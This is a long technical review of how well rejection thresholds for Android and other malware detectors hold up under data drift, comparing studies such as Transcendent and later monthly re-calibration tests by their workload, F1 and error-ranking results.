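If the labels may change in any way, no method that works without new labels can give a useful guarantee about its errors. Two months could have the same 5,000 unlabelled apps, with every prediction right in the first month and every true label reversed in the second, making every prediction wrong. The operator would see the same inputs and scores in both months, so the method would accept the same apps. If it accepted 4,600, it would make no mistakes on them in the first month and 4,600 in the second.

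Changing the predictions doesn't help, because the prediction for each accepted app is wrong in exactly one of the two months. The two months have 4,600 mistakes in total, so at least one has 2,300 or more. A method guaranteed to make mistakes on at most 1.5% of all cases, whatever happens, can therefore accept no more than 3% of them. If the guarantee is that at most 1.5% of the accepted cases are wrong, the method has to reject everything.

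A complete reversal of the labels is unlikely, but a milder version of the argument applies even when the labelling rule never changes. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies systems that imitate an expert, such as a self-driving car trained on human driving. It notes that if the new situations do not overlap with the old ones, even infinite data from the old ones cannot determine what the expert would do in the new ones. The same applies to apps unlike any in the labelled data. If 500 of the 5,000 new apps are of this kind, two labelling rules can agree on everything seen so far and disagree on all 500. The operator can reject those 500 and continue to decide the rest, but if all 5,000 were unfamiliar, the operator would have to reject every app.

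A fixed threshold is also vulnerable to repeated errors. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that an adversary who finds one wrongly classified example can repeat it. If a malware author finds an app that the detector confidently classifies as benign and submits 1,000 near-copies in a month, the running example has 1,070 silent errors among 5,600 accepted cases, an error rate of 19%, while reviewers still receive 400 cases. A score prevents this only if it puts every possible mistake above the threshold.

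An operator can prepare for some kinds of drift, but without a guarantee. Fisch and colleagues altered their training data in many ways and trained a separate model to accept only cases where the classifier's confidence was likely to match its accuracy. On new kinds of alteration, this reduced a measure of the mismatch by 18% to 25% compared with simpler selection rules. How well the method works in deployment depends on whether the simulated changes resemble the real ones.

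Feedback on past decisions makes the problem much easier. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, consider a stream in which an adversary inserts any number of cases and the true label arrives after each decision. The labelling rule stays fixed, and rejecting an inserted case carries no penalty. They prove that over $T$ cases, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, some adversary forces every method to make, on average, at least $T^{\alpha}/32$ mistakes or $T^{1-\alpha}/2$ needless rejections. For a million cases and $\alpha$ = 1/2, that is 31 mistakes or 500 needless rejections. If the adversary plans the insertions in advance, their method keeps both totals to roughly the order of $T^{3/4}$, so both approach zero as a share of the stream as it grows. A version of the method also works when labels arrive only for accepted cases, whereas a review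 queue provides labels only for rejected ones.

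## What happened when malware detectors kept one threshold for four years?

In one of the longest tests of a fixed threshold, Barbero and colleagues trained an Android malware detector and chose its rejection thresholds on apps from 2014, then ran it unchanged, month by month, on apps from 2015 to 2018. The thresholds were meant to limit the annotation workload, but the workload rose past that limit and the detector's performance on accepted apps fell. When they repeated the test with thresholds chosen to secure a minimum performance, the workload stayed low but performance dropped below that minimum.

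The data are 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious apps from AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps. The detector, Drebin, is a linear classifier that classifies an app by which components it contains, such as permissions and web addresses. Without rejection, its performance declined quickly, and Barbero and colleagues describe it as worse than random in under a year.

The rejection system, Transcendent, revises *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the score and the separate threshold for each predicted class that Transcendent uses. Jordaney and colleagues simulated drift by merging two collections of apps, which made the change abrupt and probably easy to detect. Barbero and colleagues compared the features of training and test malware using a measure that is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. It was 697 for the merged data and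 averaged 190 for their own.

### How credibility is computed

The calculation of credibility starts with a nonconformity score $\alpha$, which is higher for cases that fit their predicted class less well. For Drebin, this is the distance from the boundary with a minus sign, so the apps closest to the boundary fit worst. If the calibration data contain $n$ apps of the predicted class, with scores $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$, then

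$$\text{credibility}(x) = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha(x)\}}{n}.$$

If the detector labels an app benign, and 30 of 1,000 benign calibration apps lie at least as close to the boundary as that app, its credibility is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.05 for benign predictions, the system rejects the app.

Other classifiers need a different nonconformity score. For a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, the score can be the share of trees whose prediction differs from the forest's.

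The method comes from conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The guarantee requires that every new case belongs to a known class and that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A very low credibility suggests that one of these assumptions has failed, which Barbero and colleagues interpret as a sign of drift. Because the guarantee doesn't hold when the assumptions fail, Transcendent guarantees neither a rejection rate nor an error rate after deployment.

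With Drebin's nonconformity score, credibility is low only near the boundary. If a new malware family falls far inside the benign region, its apps get high credibility and the system accepts them as benign, even if they resemble nothing in the training data.

### Making the calibration affordable

The original Transcend left out one training app at a time, retrained the detector on the rest, and computed the credibility of the missing app. Training Drebin once took about ten minutes, so Barbero and colleagues estimated that calibrating it this way would take 1.9 years of processor time. They tested three faster versions of the procedure.

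The approximate version, which leaves out a tenth of the apps at a time, took 46 hours. The inductive version sets some apps aside for calibration and trains on the rest. It took 11.5 hours, but it has fewer apps to train on, and an unlucky split can make the calibration apps unrepresentative.

The cross-conformal version divides the apps into ten parts and trains ten detectors, each calibrated on the part it did not train on. It accepts a prediction if more than half of the detectors vote to accept it. This took about 36 hours. During deployment, an operator can change the number of votes required without calibrating again. Requiring more votes leads to more rejections, and when Barbero and colleagues required all ten, the system eventually rejected every app.

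The faster versions seem to perform nearly as well as the original method. In a Windows malware test small enough for the original to be practical to run, its F1 on accepted programs averaged 0.97 over seven months, and the faster versions scored between 0.94 and 1.00.

### Searching for the thresholds

The search for the two thresholds maximised F1 on accepted apps while keeping rejections below 15%. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this limit would mean about 20 rejections a day.

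The search tried random pairs and kept the best one that stayed within the limit. It stopped after 100,000 pairs, or earlier if 3,000 in a row brought no improvement. The original Transcend checked every combination on a grid, which becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. With 100 possible values per threshold, two classes give 10,000 combinations and five classes give ten billion.

### Four years with rejections capped at 15%

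Rejections began near the 15% limit and rose slowly each year. They averaged 26 a day over the four years, or roughly 20% of apps instead of the planned 15%.

The table below gives F1 averaged over the 48 test months. For comparison, Barbero and colleagues also set thresholds on the detector's ordinary class probabilities.

| Version | No rejection | Accepted (credibility) | Rejected (credibility) | Accepted (probability) | Rejected (probability) |
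|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Inductive | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

On average, credibility clearly separated apps the detector handled well from apps it handled badly. But with the approximate and inductive versions, F1 on accepted apps stayed above 0.8 for two years and then fell below it. Barbero and colleagues attribute a sudden drop in the last three months to the small number of apps AndroZoo collected then.

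The extra rejections were largely useful. As the detector got worse, the system rejected a growing share of malware, while the share of harmless apps it rejected stayed fairly stable. This suggests that most of the detector's decline came from changes in malware, and that the system sent many of the changed apps to reviewers.

The cross-conformal version has the highest F1 on accepted apps, but it may also have rejected more apps. Barbero and colleagues give only a single average workload for all three versions, so it is unclear how much of the cross-conformal version's advantage comes from choosing better which apps to reject.

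They also tried adding a second score, confidence, which is one minus the highest credibility the app would have had under any other class. Adding it raised the average F1 of the inductive version from 0.76 to 0.89 but made little difference to the other two. It also doubles the number of thresholds to search for.

### Why probabilities did so much worse

Thresholds on probabilities barely helped. With the inductive version, F1 was even higher on the rejected apps than on the accepted ones.

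Credibility's advantage over probability may not come from ranking errors better. Drebin's credibility depends only on the predicted class and the distance from the boundary, and the usual conversion of that distance into a probability keeps the apps in the same order. If Barbero and colleagues used such a conversion, both scores ranked the apps within each predicted class identically, at least for the approximate and inductive versions. The advantage would then come mainly from where the search placed the two thresholds. The predictions also seem to have differed slightly, because F1 without rejection was 0.02 to 0.04 lower in the probability tests.

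Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) report more favourable evidence on probabilities in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*. They built 24 Android malware detectors by combining four designs with six methods of improving uncertainty estimates. They found that the estimates helped when the data shifted, but not when attackers altered apps to evade detection. The poor result for Drebin's probabilities may therefore not apply to other detectors.

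Two competing systems also did badly over the first two test years. CP-Reject ranks a whole month's predictions at once, and Barbero and colleagues set it to reject 15% every month. That kept the workload steady, but F1 was similar for accepted apps, rejected apps and all apps, so CP-Reject was not picking out the mistakes. DroidEvolver compares each new app with a small store of earlier ones, and rejected more correct predictions than it kept. Barbero and colleagues suspect the store was too small to represent the app population. Both systems used different classifiers from Transcendent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rejection method.

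### What the F1 figures hide

The zero F1 on rejected apps means that the detector correctly identified no malware among them. It could still have classified any number of harmless apps correctly, so the score doesn't support Barbero and colleagues' conclusion that the detector would have misclassified every rejected app.

The system rejected 26.45 apps a day, or about 38,600 in four years. The dataset contains only 26,387 malicious apps, so at least 12,000 of the rejected apps were harmless. Rejecting a harmless app prevented a false alarm if the detector had called it malware, but made reviewers check a correct prediction if the detector had called it benign. F1 on these harmless apps is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two.

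F1 on accepted apps is also a poor guide to the number of silent errors. Suppose the system accepts 4,000 apps in each of two months. In the first month it detects 400 malicious apps and makes 200 mistakes, and in the second it detects 40 and makes 20. F1 is 0.8 in both months, but the error rate on accepted apps falls from 5% to 0.5%.

The only error counts that Barbero and colleagues give come from a side experiment, in which they compared the random search with the full grid. They trained and calibrated on one month and tested on the other 59. The reported precision and recall match the counts only if harmless apps are the positive class, which means that the remaining errors are missed malware:

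| | False alarms | Missed malware | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 19,486 | 3,529 | 0.95 |
| Thresholds from the full grid | 0 | 2,187 | 0.99 |
| Thresholds from the random search | 0 | 3,259 | 0.99 |

The random search needed 10,000 trials instead of the grid search's 1.3 million, and Barbero and colleagues found no significant difference in performance. But the random search's thresholds removed every false alarm and only 8% of the missed malware from the accepted set, while the grid's removed 38% of the missed malware, so the random search left almost 50% more of it. That difference would matter to an operator whose main concern is malware passing as benign.

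### Four years with a minimum F1

Barbero and colleagues also calibrated the inductive version in reverse, searching for the thresholds that rejected the fewest apps while keeping F1 on accepted apps at 0.8 or higher. This is the closest the study comes to using a target error rate, although a minimum F1 does not determine the share of accepted predictions that are wrong.

| | Rejections capped at 15% | F1 of at least 0.8 |
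|---|---|---|
| What the search optimised | Highest F1 on accepted apps | Fewest rejections |
| Rejections in deployment | Began near 15% and rose | Stayed below 10% |
| F1 on accepted apps | Above 0.8 for two years, then lower | Began near 0.8 and fell |
| F1 on rejected apps | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, the constrained quantity started close to its limit and then drifted past it. The threshold search helps explain why. More rejections usually make a higher F1 possible, so maximizing F1 tends to use nearly all the rejections allowed, and minimizing rejections tends to lower F1 almost to the required minimum. Either way, the system starts deployment with almost no margin, and even mild drift in the wrong direction breaks the limit.

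Calibrating to a stricter limit would leave a margin, but the operator has to guess its size. In the capped test, a limit of 15% led to an average rejection rate of about 20%. If rejections always grew in that proportion, an operator who could handle at most 15% should have calibrated for about 11%, but nobody could have known this in 2014.

Capping rejections during calibration did not stop the reviewers' workload from growing or F1 on accepted apps from declining. The choice of limit mainly determined whether the system started with more work for reviewers and a higher F1, or with less work and a lower F1.

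Barbero and colleagues therefore advise operators to treat the limits as rough figures. Operators should choose them based on how many cases will arrive, how many rejected cases the organisation can process, and how long the model will run before retraining. Drift usually grows with time, so a limit that is adequate for six months may be far too loose for four years.

### Is a rising rejection rate good news?

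Barbero and colleagues welcome the growth in rejections, provided that most of the rejected predictions would have been wrong, because they think it is often better to withhold a prediction than to act on a mistake. A rising rejection rate is also a sign that the model is ageing, which gives engineers time to retrain it before the errors do much damage.

Whether an operator can handle the extra rejections depends on how much work each one takes, and not every rejected case needs an expert. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a website that looks for fake accounts. If the system confidently flags an account, the owner has to prove their identity, but if it rejects its own prediction, the owner only has to solve a CAPTCHA. A few thousand extra rejections would then be a small burden on the website.

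Growth of a third is more serious for a team of malware analysts. The average of 26 a day is well below the 80 reviews a day in the simulation by Miller and colleagues, but that average depends on the size of the research sample.

The rejection rate is only a partly reliable warning. In the test with a minimum F1, performance on accepted apps decayed while rejections stayed below 10%. An operator who waited for a large rise in rejections would have retrained too late or not at all. Given Li and colleagues' findings, the rejection rate may also give no warning of deliberate evasion.

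### Windows programs and PDF files

Barbero and colleagues repeated the capped test with the inductive version on two other kinds of malware. The first dataset has about 117,000 Windows programs from 2017. They trained on the first five months and tested on the remaining seven. When a surge of unfamiliar malware arrived in the sixth month, the system rejected more programs and made no additional errors on those it accepted. Thresholds on probabilities failed to handle the surge and rejected many correct predictions.

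The second dataset has about 189,000 PDF files from five weeks in 2012. These data hardly drifted, partly because the features were designed to be stable. F1 on accepted files reached 1.0, and almost all the rejected predictions were wrong. Rejecting files by probability worked much better here than on the Android apps, although it rejected too few.

These tests show that the method is not limited to Android apps or to one type of classifier. They are too short to show how a threshold performs over several years, so the four-year evidence still comes from a single collection of apps. Later work has partly reused that collection. According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), in 2023 Chow and colleagues analysed the same data as Transcend to find which malware families contributed most to the drift. Herzog and colleagues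 have since retested credibility on newer apps, but they reset the thresholds every month.

### Fixed thresholds outside malware

In a study of network attacks, the workload missed its target in the opposite direction. In *A Reliable Stream Learning Model for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Horchulhack, Viegas and Santin (2026) used 81 million records of 2014 internet traffic between Japan and the United States, about 4% of them attacks. They trained three classifiers on the January traffic and used the February traffic to set thresholds so that two would reject 10% of cases and the third 15%. They then kept the classifiers and thresholds unchanged for the rest of the year.

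The combined system rejected 1.09% of the traffic on average, so reviewers would have had far less work than expected from the thresholds. But rejection did not improve the decisions. The system recognised 84.7% of attacks and 95.2% of normal traffic, compared with 86.4% and 96.0% for the same classifiers without rejection.

The voting rule alone could explain the low rejection rate, even without drift. The system rejects a case only if at least two of its three classifiers reject it. If their rejections were independent, the system would reject 3.7% of cases without drift. A flowchart in the same paper shows a stricter rule, under which all three must reject the case, and that would give 0.15%. The observed rate lies between these figures. An operator who combines several classifiers should therefore set the budget for the combined system, not for each classifier separately.

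The error figures are uncertain too, because the labels came from an automatic anomaly detector. If the detector missed an attack and a classifier caught it, Horchulhack and colleagues counted the classifier's answer as an error.

Financial markets also drift, but a study of selective trading provides less evidence about long-term use. Chalkidis (2021), in *Trading via Selective Classification*, predicted whether the prices of five metals would rise or fall in the next half hour, using data from 2011 to 2019. The system traded only when its confidence was above a threshold. It made predictions for 37% to 63% of the periods, depending on the model and its inputs, and selection raised accuracy in every case, by one to three percentage points. For example, one model's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 56.5% when it predicted only 38% of price movements.

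Chalkidis retrained the models for each new six-month test period and combined the results from all periods. The combined results show that selection helped on later data, but they don't show whether coverage or accuracy drifted from the values expected when the threshold was chosen.

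## Does re-fitting the threshold each month on unlabelled scores keep it on target?

Re-fitting the threshold each month usually brings the number of rejections closer to the quota, but it is still far off, and the accepted decisions do not become more reliable. The main evidence comes from AURORA, a framework that Herzog and colleagues used to test malware detectors on 157,012 Android apps from 2022 to 2024. With a quota of 400 rejections a month, re-fitting cut the median deviation from 257 to 148 rejections, but the average F1 on accepted apps fell from 34.1% to 31.5%.

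In this test, only the threshold was set without labels. The models were given 400 new labels every month and retrained on them. The results therefore apply to a threshold on a regularly updated model and may not hold for a system that runs for years without labels.

### How the simulation worked

The apps come from Hypercube, which Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues designed to avoid several sources of bias in earlier datasets (*Beyond the TESSERACT*, 2025). All the apps were on Google Play, and they are ordered by upload date. An app counts as malware if at least two antivirus products flag it, and apps that exactly one product flags are excluded. Malware makes up 10% of the dataset by design.

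Each model first trained on 67,953 labelled apps from 2021. From January 2022 on, it classified each month's apps, received labels for the 400 with the least certain predictions, and retrained. Herzog and colleagues used the first six months only for calibration and the remaining 30 for evaluation. They ran every system five times with different random seeds.

They compared sixteen systems, each a classifier paired with an uncertainty score. The systems use ten classifiers, two of which, CADE and HCC (the neural-network detector of Chen and colleagues), each appear with two scores. Four further systems combine Transcendent's credibility with Drebin or with DeepDrebin, a small neural network that uses Drebin's features.

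All sixteen systems went through three ways of setting the threshold:

- **Frozen:** the 2,400th largest score from January to June 2022, used for all 30 months.
- **Growing pool:** a new threshold each month, from the scores of all preceding months.
- **Rolling:** a new threshold each month, from the scores of the last six months only.

The quantile rule set all three thresholds for a quota of 400 a month. Herzog and colleagues applied them to the same recorded predictions and scores.

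Earlier versions of the study contain different figures. Their text described monthly re-calibration, but a reviewer found that the released code set the threshold only once. Herzog and colleagues recomputed all threshold-based results for the version revised in autumn 2026.

### Closer to the quota, but still far from it

To measure how well a threshold kept to the quota, Herzog and colleagues took the root mean square of the monthly misses. With $r_i$ rejections in month $i$, this is

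$$\text{deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}(r_i - 400)^2}.$$

| Across the sixteen systems | Frozen | Growing pool | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median deviation from the quota | 257 | 205 | 148 |
| Mean deviation from the quota | 340 | 313 | 305 |
| Median rejections a month | 210 | 260 | 358 |
| Mean rejections a month | 301 | 329 | 417 |
| Mean F1 on accepted apps | 34.1% | 33.0% | 31.5% |
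| Mean change in F1 from rejecting | −2.3 points | −3.4 points | −4.8 points |

The rolling threshold has the lowest median deviation, but at 148 it is still about seven times what chance alone would cause in the running example. The growing pool adapts slowly because most of its scores are old. By December 2024 it holds 35 months of scores, and the latest six months make up less than a fifth of them.

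The mean deviation hardly improves, because a few systems behave very differently from the rest:

| Classifier and score | Rejections a month, frozen | Rejections a month, rolling | Deviation, frozen | Deviation, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, class probability | 104 | 333 | 301 | 163 |
| DeepDrebin, credibility (cross-conformal) | 288 | 397 | 140 | 116 |
| Random forest, class probability | 415 | 396 | 94 | 90 |
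| HCC, pseudo-loss | 1,159 | 570 | 1,021 | 288 |
| CADE, distance | 196 | 462 | 459 | 830 |
| CADE, class probability | 775 | 993 | 1,135 | 1,877 |

With the frozen threshold, DeepDrebin sent reviewers about a quarter as much work as they had time for, and HCC with its pseudo-loss score sent almost three times as much. Rolling re-calibration brought both much closer to the target of 400, and it reduced the deviation from the target for thirteen of the sixteen systems.

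Re-fitting the threshold each month increased the deviation for both CADE systems and for RAMDA, another neural-network detector. The monthly rejection counts from CADE's distance score varied enormously, although their average of 462 looks acceptable. The tied scores described earlier were a problem for CADE's class probabilities, and in 31 of 150 monthly runs (30 months with five seeds), the threshold accepted fewer than 20 apps.

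In another test, the models gained only 50 labels a month while the quota stayed at 400. With the rolling threshold, the median system rejected about 330 apps a month, close to the 358 in the main test. Monthly rejections again varied most with CADE's class probability, from 33 to 2,216.

### The effect of falling arrivals

If a frozen threshold had kept rejecting the same share of apps, the fall in arrivals from about 5,600 a month to 1,700 would have left it with about 300 rejections a month, about 100 short of the quota. DeepDrebin had only 104, so the share of its scores above the threshold also fell by roughly two thirds. For HCC's pseudo-loss, that share must have risen steeply, because rejections nearly tripled while arrivals fell.

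The frozen threshold produced an average of 301 rejections, almost exactly the expected 300, but only because large increases in a few systems happened to cancel decreases in most of the others.

A rolling threshold also rejects too few apps when arrivals are falling, because it is set as if the coming month will bring as many apps as the average of the last six. If arrivals had fallen evenly, by about 134 a month, the calibration window would have averaged about 470 more apps a month than the month the threshold was applied to. In the middle of the period, with 3,650 arrivals, unchanged scores would then have produced about 354 rejections instead of 400, and the median system rejected 358.

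This lag may also explain much of a trend that Herzog and colleagues attribute to drift. They found that meeting the quota required rejecting an average of 11.7% of apps each month, but thirteen systems averaged only 8.9% to 11.4%. For twelve of these, the shortfall grew over time. Under the same assumption of an even fall, the lag alone would increase the shortfall from about half a percentage point to five points. They did not test whether forecasting arrivals would reduce the shortfall.

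The lag cannot explain why three systems rejected too many apps. HCC's pseudo-loss rejected 16.2% on average, and its excess grew by 0.23 percentage points a month. The scores were rising too fast for a six-month window to track.

### How many mistakes the rejections can catch

An accurate rejection count is useful only if the rejected apps contain many of the mistakes. To test this separately from the threshold, Herzog and colleagues counted how many of each month's mistakes were among the 400 most uncertain apps. On average, the best system, a detector called DRMD that learns by trial and error, captured 30.6% of the mistakes, and the worst captured 17.2%. Choosing 400 apps at random would have captured 11.7%.

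In principle, the result could have been much better. The typical system was wrong on about 8% of apps, so any month with under 4,900 arrivals had fewer than 400 mistakes, and a perfect score would have ranked them all in the top 400. The running example, in which 400 reviews catch 63% of the mistakes, is optimistic for these data.

For the ranking as a whole, Herzog and colleagues averaged the accepted-set error over every possible coverage and subtracted the value for a perfect ranking. If $E_j$ is the number of mistakes among the $j$ most confident predictions, the average over $n$ cases is

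$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{E_1}{1} + \frac{E_2}{2} + \dots + \frac{E_n}{n}\right).$$

This is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and the excess area is this value minus the value for a perfect ranking. Confident mistakes count heavily because they stay in the accepted set at almost every threshold. In a month of 5,000 apps, a mistake on the most confident prediction counts about 13 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

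DeepDrebin had the smallest excess area, with an accepted-set error averaging 4.5 percentage points above that of a perfect ranking. Even if it had rejected half of all apps, it would still have been wrong on 4.6% of those it accepted. CADE's distance score had the largest excess area, at 8.2 points. Among the 1% of apps it rated most certain, 16.8% of the predictions were wrong, and the error stayed above the typical 8% until coverage reached about 35%. At very low coverage, tightening this threshold would have raised the error rate among accepted apps.

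DRMD had the highest F1, at 43.5%, but not the best ranking. Its most doubtful predictions were a fairly good guide to mistakes, and it caught more of them in the top 400 than any other detector, but 13% of its most confident 1% of predictions were wrong.

### The same predictions, with gains or losses

Under the rolling threshold, rejection lowered F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the sixteen systems. These systems withheld correct malware detections faster than mistakes. The two pairs that share a classifier make it possible to compare scores on identical predictions:

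| Classifier and score | Excess area | Mistakes among the 400 most doubtful apps | Rejections a month | Change in F1 from rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCC, class probability | 5.4 | 27.4% | 352 | −13.3 points |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 7.1 | 17.2% | 570 | +4.1 points |
| CADE, class probability | 7.0 | 21.4% | 993 | −35.5 points |
| CADE, distance | 8.2 | 18.0% | 462 | +4.2 points |

HCC's pseudo-loss treats the predicted class as the true label. It is high when an app lies far from labelled apps of that class, close to apps of the other class, or near the boundary between them. CADE's distance score measures how far an app is from the centre of each known group, adjusted for how spread out the group is.

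In both pairs, the score that ranked mistakes better led to a lower F1 because of which predictions it marked as doubtful. A score that sends only "benign" predictions to reviewers cannot remove a correct malware detection from the accepted set. If a score also marks borderline malware detections as doubtful, it may catch more mistakes, but it also withholds some correct detections. The number of rejected apps also differed, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the ranking.

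The better choice of HCC score depends on what happens to the rejected apps. If reviewers check all of them, they recover the withheld detections, and the class probability is more useful because it lets them find more mistakes per 400 reviews. If the system's decisions must be used without review, F1 on the accepted apps matters more. Herzog and colleagues note that this F1 does not measure the final result after review.

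The same effect explains why average F1 was lower with the rolling threshold than with the frozen one. Most systems rejected far too few apps under the frozen threshold, and additional rejections removed correct detections along with mistakes. When Herzog and colleagues met the quota exactly, by selecting the 400 most doubtful apps each month in hindsight, average F1 on the remaining apps was another 1.8 points lower.

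Comparing systems at a frozen threshold can also rank the wrong one first. HCC's pseudo-loss had the highest F1 on accepted apps, at 53.7%, but it rejected an average of 38% of arrivals to reach that score. With the rolling threshold, its F1 fell to 43.2%. DeepDrebin with cross-conformal credibility then ranked first at 45.4%, and it rejected almost exactly the planned number of apps. Rejection improved all four credibility systems by 6 to 7 points.

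### The error ranking decays

Even with 400 new labels a month, every system became worse at detecting malware in all 80 runs (sixteen systems with five seeds each). F1 without rejection fell by 0.81 to 1.61 percentage points a month. DeepDrebin's rate of 1.23 points would add up to about 36 points over the 30 months.

The uncertainty scores also became worse at ranking mistakes above correct predictions. Herzog and colleagues measured this with the failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mistake has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction from the same month. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike the excess area, this measure does not rise just because the classifier makes more mistakes.

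| Classifier and score | First six months | Last six months |
|---|---|---|
| DRMD, class probability | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| DeepDrebin, class probability | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Random forest, class probability | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| DeepDrebin, credibility (cross-conformal) | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HCC, class probability | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| CADE, class probability | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The estimated trend was downward for thirteen of the sixteen systems. By the end, HCC's pseudo-loss ranked mistakes as slightly less doubtful than correct predictions. The same model's class probability held steady, so ageing predictions alone cannot explain the decay. CADE's class probability improved, but from close to chance. Credibility's ranking decayed faster than that of the Drebin and DeepDrebin systems without credibility.

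Re-fitting the threshold changes only the number of cases above the cut-off, so it cannot correct a ranking that is getting worse. DeepDrebin's rejection rate stayed almost the same distance from the quota throughout while its F1 and ranking both declined, so an operator who monitored only the workload would have missed the decline.

The choice of which apps to label may have contributed. People labelled only apps for which a model's prediction was uncertain, so they rarely corrected a confident mistake. DeepDrebin and HCC were retrained on their most recent 5,000 labels. At 400 new labels a month, all 5,000 came from apps chosen this way after about a year. This explanation is conjecture, because Herzog and colleagues did not test the effect of labelling randomly chosen apps instead.

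### Milder results on three older datasets

Herzog and colleagues also tested five of the methods on three older Android datasets, again with monthly retraining and rolling thresholds. One comes from the AndroZoo archive and covers 2020 and 2021. APIGraph covers 2013 to 2018, and the third is the dataset that Barbero and colleagues built for Transcendent. The results for DeepDrebin with its class probability and a quota of 400 were much better than on Hypercube:

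| | Hypercube | AndroZoo | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months evaluated | 30 | 17 | 65 | 35 |
| F1 without rejection | 38.5% | 69.7% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Trend in F1, points a month | −1.23 | +1.87 | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Change in F1 from rejecting | −7.4 points | +11.0 points | +3.3 points | +4.5 points |
| Mistakes among the 400 most doubtful apps | 30.3% | 64.0% | 70.6% | 60.5% |
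| The same for 400 random apps | 11.7% | 37.0% | 11.8% | 15.4% |
| Failure AUROC, first to last six months | 0.72 to 0.65 | 0.78 to 0.75 | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.72 |

Rejection raised F1 for DeepDrebin and all four credibility systems on every older dataset and at every quota from 50 to 400, so the constant decline in F1 seems specific to Hypercube. The ranking could still get worse even when F1 did not. On the Transcendent data, DeepDrebin's F1 showed no trend, but its failure AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.72. With only 50 labels a month on AndroZoo, its F1 rose by 1.81 points a month while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

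Other systems did badly even on these easier data. On APIGraph, the 400 apps that were most doubtful by CADE's class probability contained 8.0% of the mistakes, so reviewers would have found more mistakes by choosing 400 apps at random.

Rejecting apps by HCC's pseudo-loss raised F1 at small quotas and lowered it at a large one. On AndroZoo, the pseudo-loss captured 71.8% of the mistakes, yet rejection at a quota of 400 lowered F1 by 33 points. The threshold rejected only about 17% of apps on average, but these included many correct detections. At quotas of 50 and 100, which also provided fewer training labels, rejection raised F1 by 1.3 and 3.4 points.

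The differences between datasets may partly reflect how researchers collected them. Chow and colleagues found that most of APIGraph's malware came from the VirusShare collection and nearly all its harmless apps from Google Play, so a detector can learn to recognise an app's origin. In their experiment, the detector Drebin reached an F1 of 0.78 when both classes came from Google Play and 0.90 when each class came from a different market. When they swapped the two classes' markets in the test data, F1 dropped to 0.08.

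The labels differ as well. APIGraph counts an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flag it. The Transcendent dataset requires four, and Hypercube requires only two, so it includes more borderline malware. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a minimum of two, HCC's average F1 without retraining fell from 0.84 to 0.77, and to 0.68 over the last 18 months. Herzog and colleagues do not name a single cause for the milder results, and some models also used different training procedures on the older data.

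### How far the figures carry

Hypercube is harder than its predecessors, but it is still a constructed sample. Chow and colleagues fixed its share of malware at 10%, based on a 2019 estimate that they say may be out of date. When they sampled Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023 without fixing the share, fewer than 1% were malicious under the same label rule. F1 depends strongly on this share, so the figures are better for comparing systems than for predicting results in a real app store. The fall in Hypercube's monthly arrivals may not match actual uploads either.

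The five seeds show how much chance in training affects the results, but all five cover the same months. Chow and colleagues show that the choice of period can matter a great deal. On the Transcendent dataset, Drebin's average F1 in the year after training ranged from 0.63 to 0.80, depending on the training year.

Herzog and colleagues also assume that every requested label arrives immediately and is correct. They did not test deliberate evasion, detectors with other kinds of features, or malware outside Android, and they do not claim that the differences between systems are statistically significant. Anyone can recompute the published results from the recorded predictions, but a later run with the same settings did not exactly reproduce the training of six of the classifiers because the original version of the code was lost.

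### Why rejections fell here but rose in the four-year test

When Barbero and colleagues left both the model and the thresholds unchanged, rejections rose from about 15% to an average of roughly 20%. In Herzog and colleagues' test, thirteen of the sixteen systems fell short of the quota with a frozen threshold.

Falling arrivals account for part of the difference, because Herzog and colleagues report counts while Barbero and colleagues report shares. For most systems, the share above the threshold must also have fallen. If the scores had not changed, a frozen threshold would have produced about 300 rejections a month, but the median system produced 210.

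Credibility alone cannot explain the rise. Drebin with inductive credibility, the closest match to Barbero and colleagues' system, rejected only 224 apps a month under the frozen threshold. Retraining does not always reduce rejections either. HCC's two scores came from the same retrained model and apps, yet the class probability led to 145 rejections a month and the pseudo-loss to 1,159. The direction of the change therefore depends at least partly on the score.

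Retraining is still a plausible reason why most counts fell. A model recently trained on doubtful apps may be more confident about similar ones the next month, whereas the 2014 model of Barbero and colleagues was applied to apps that were less and less like its training data. The counts based on credibility may also have fallen because Herzog and colleagues added the apps with the lowest credibility, once labelled, to the examples used for comparison. As such examples accumulate, an equally unusual new app stands out less, so its credibility is higher and the system accepts it.

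Neither study tests these explanations directly. The two tests differ in their apps, label rules and how they choose thresholds, as well as in retraining. Herzog and colleagues ran retrained models on the Transcendent dataset, but they report only rolling thresholds there, which would hide a gradual rise in the scores. To isolate the effect of retraining, researchers would have to run Drebin with credibility on one dataset with a frozen threshold, once with monthly labels and once without.

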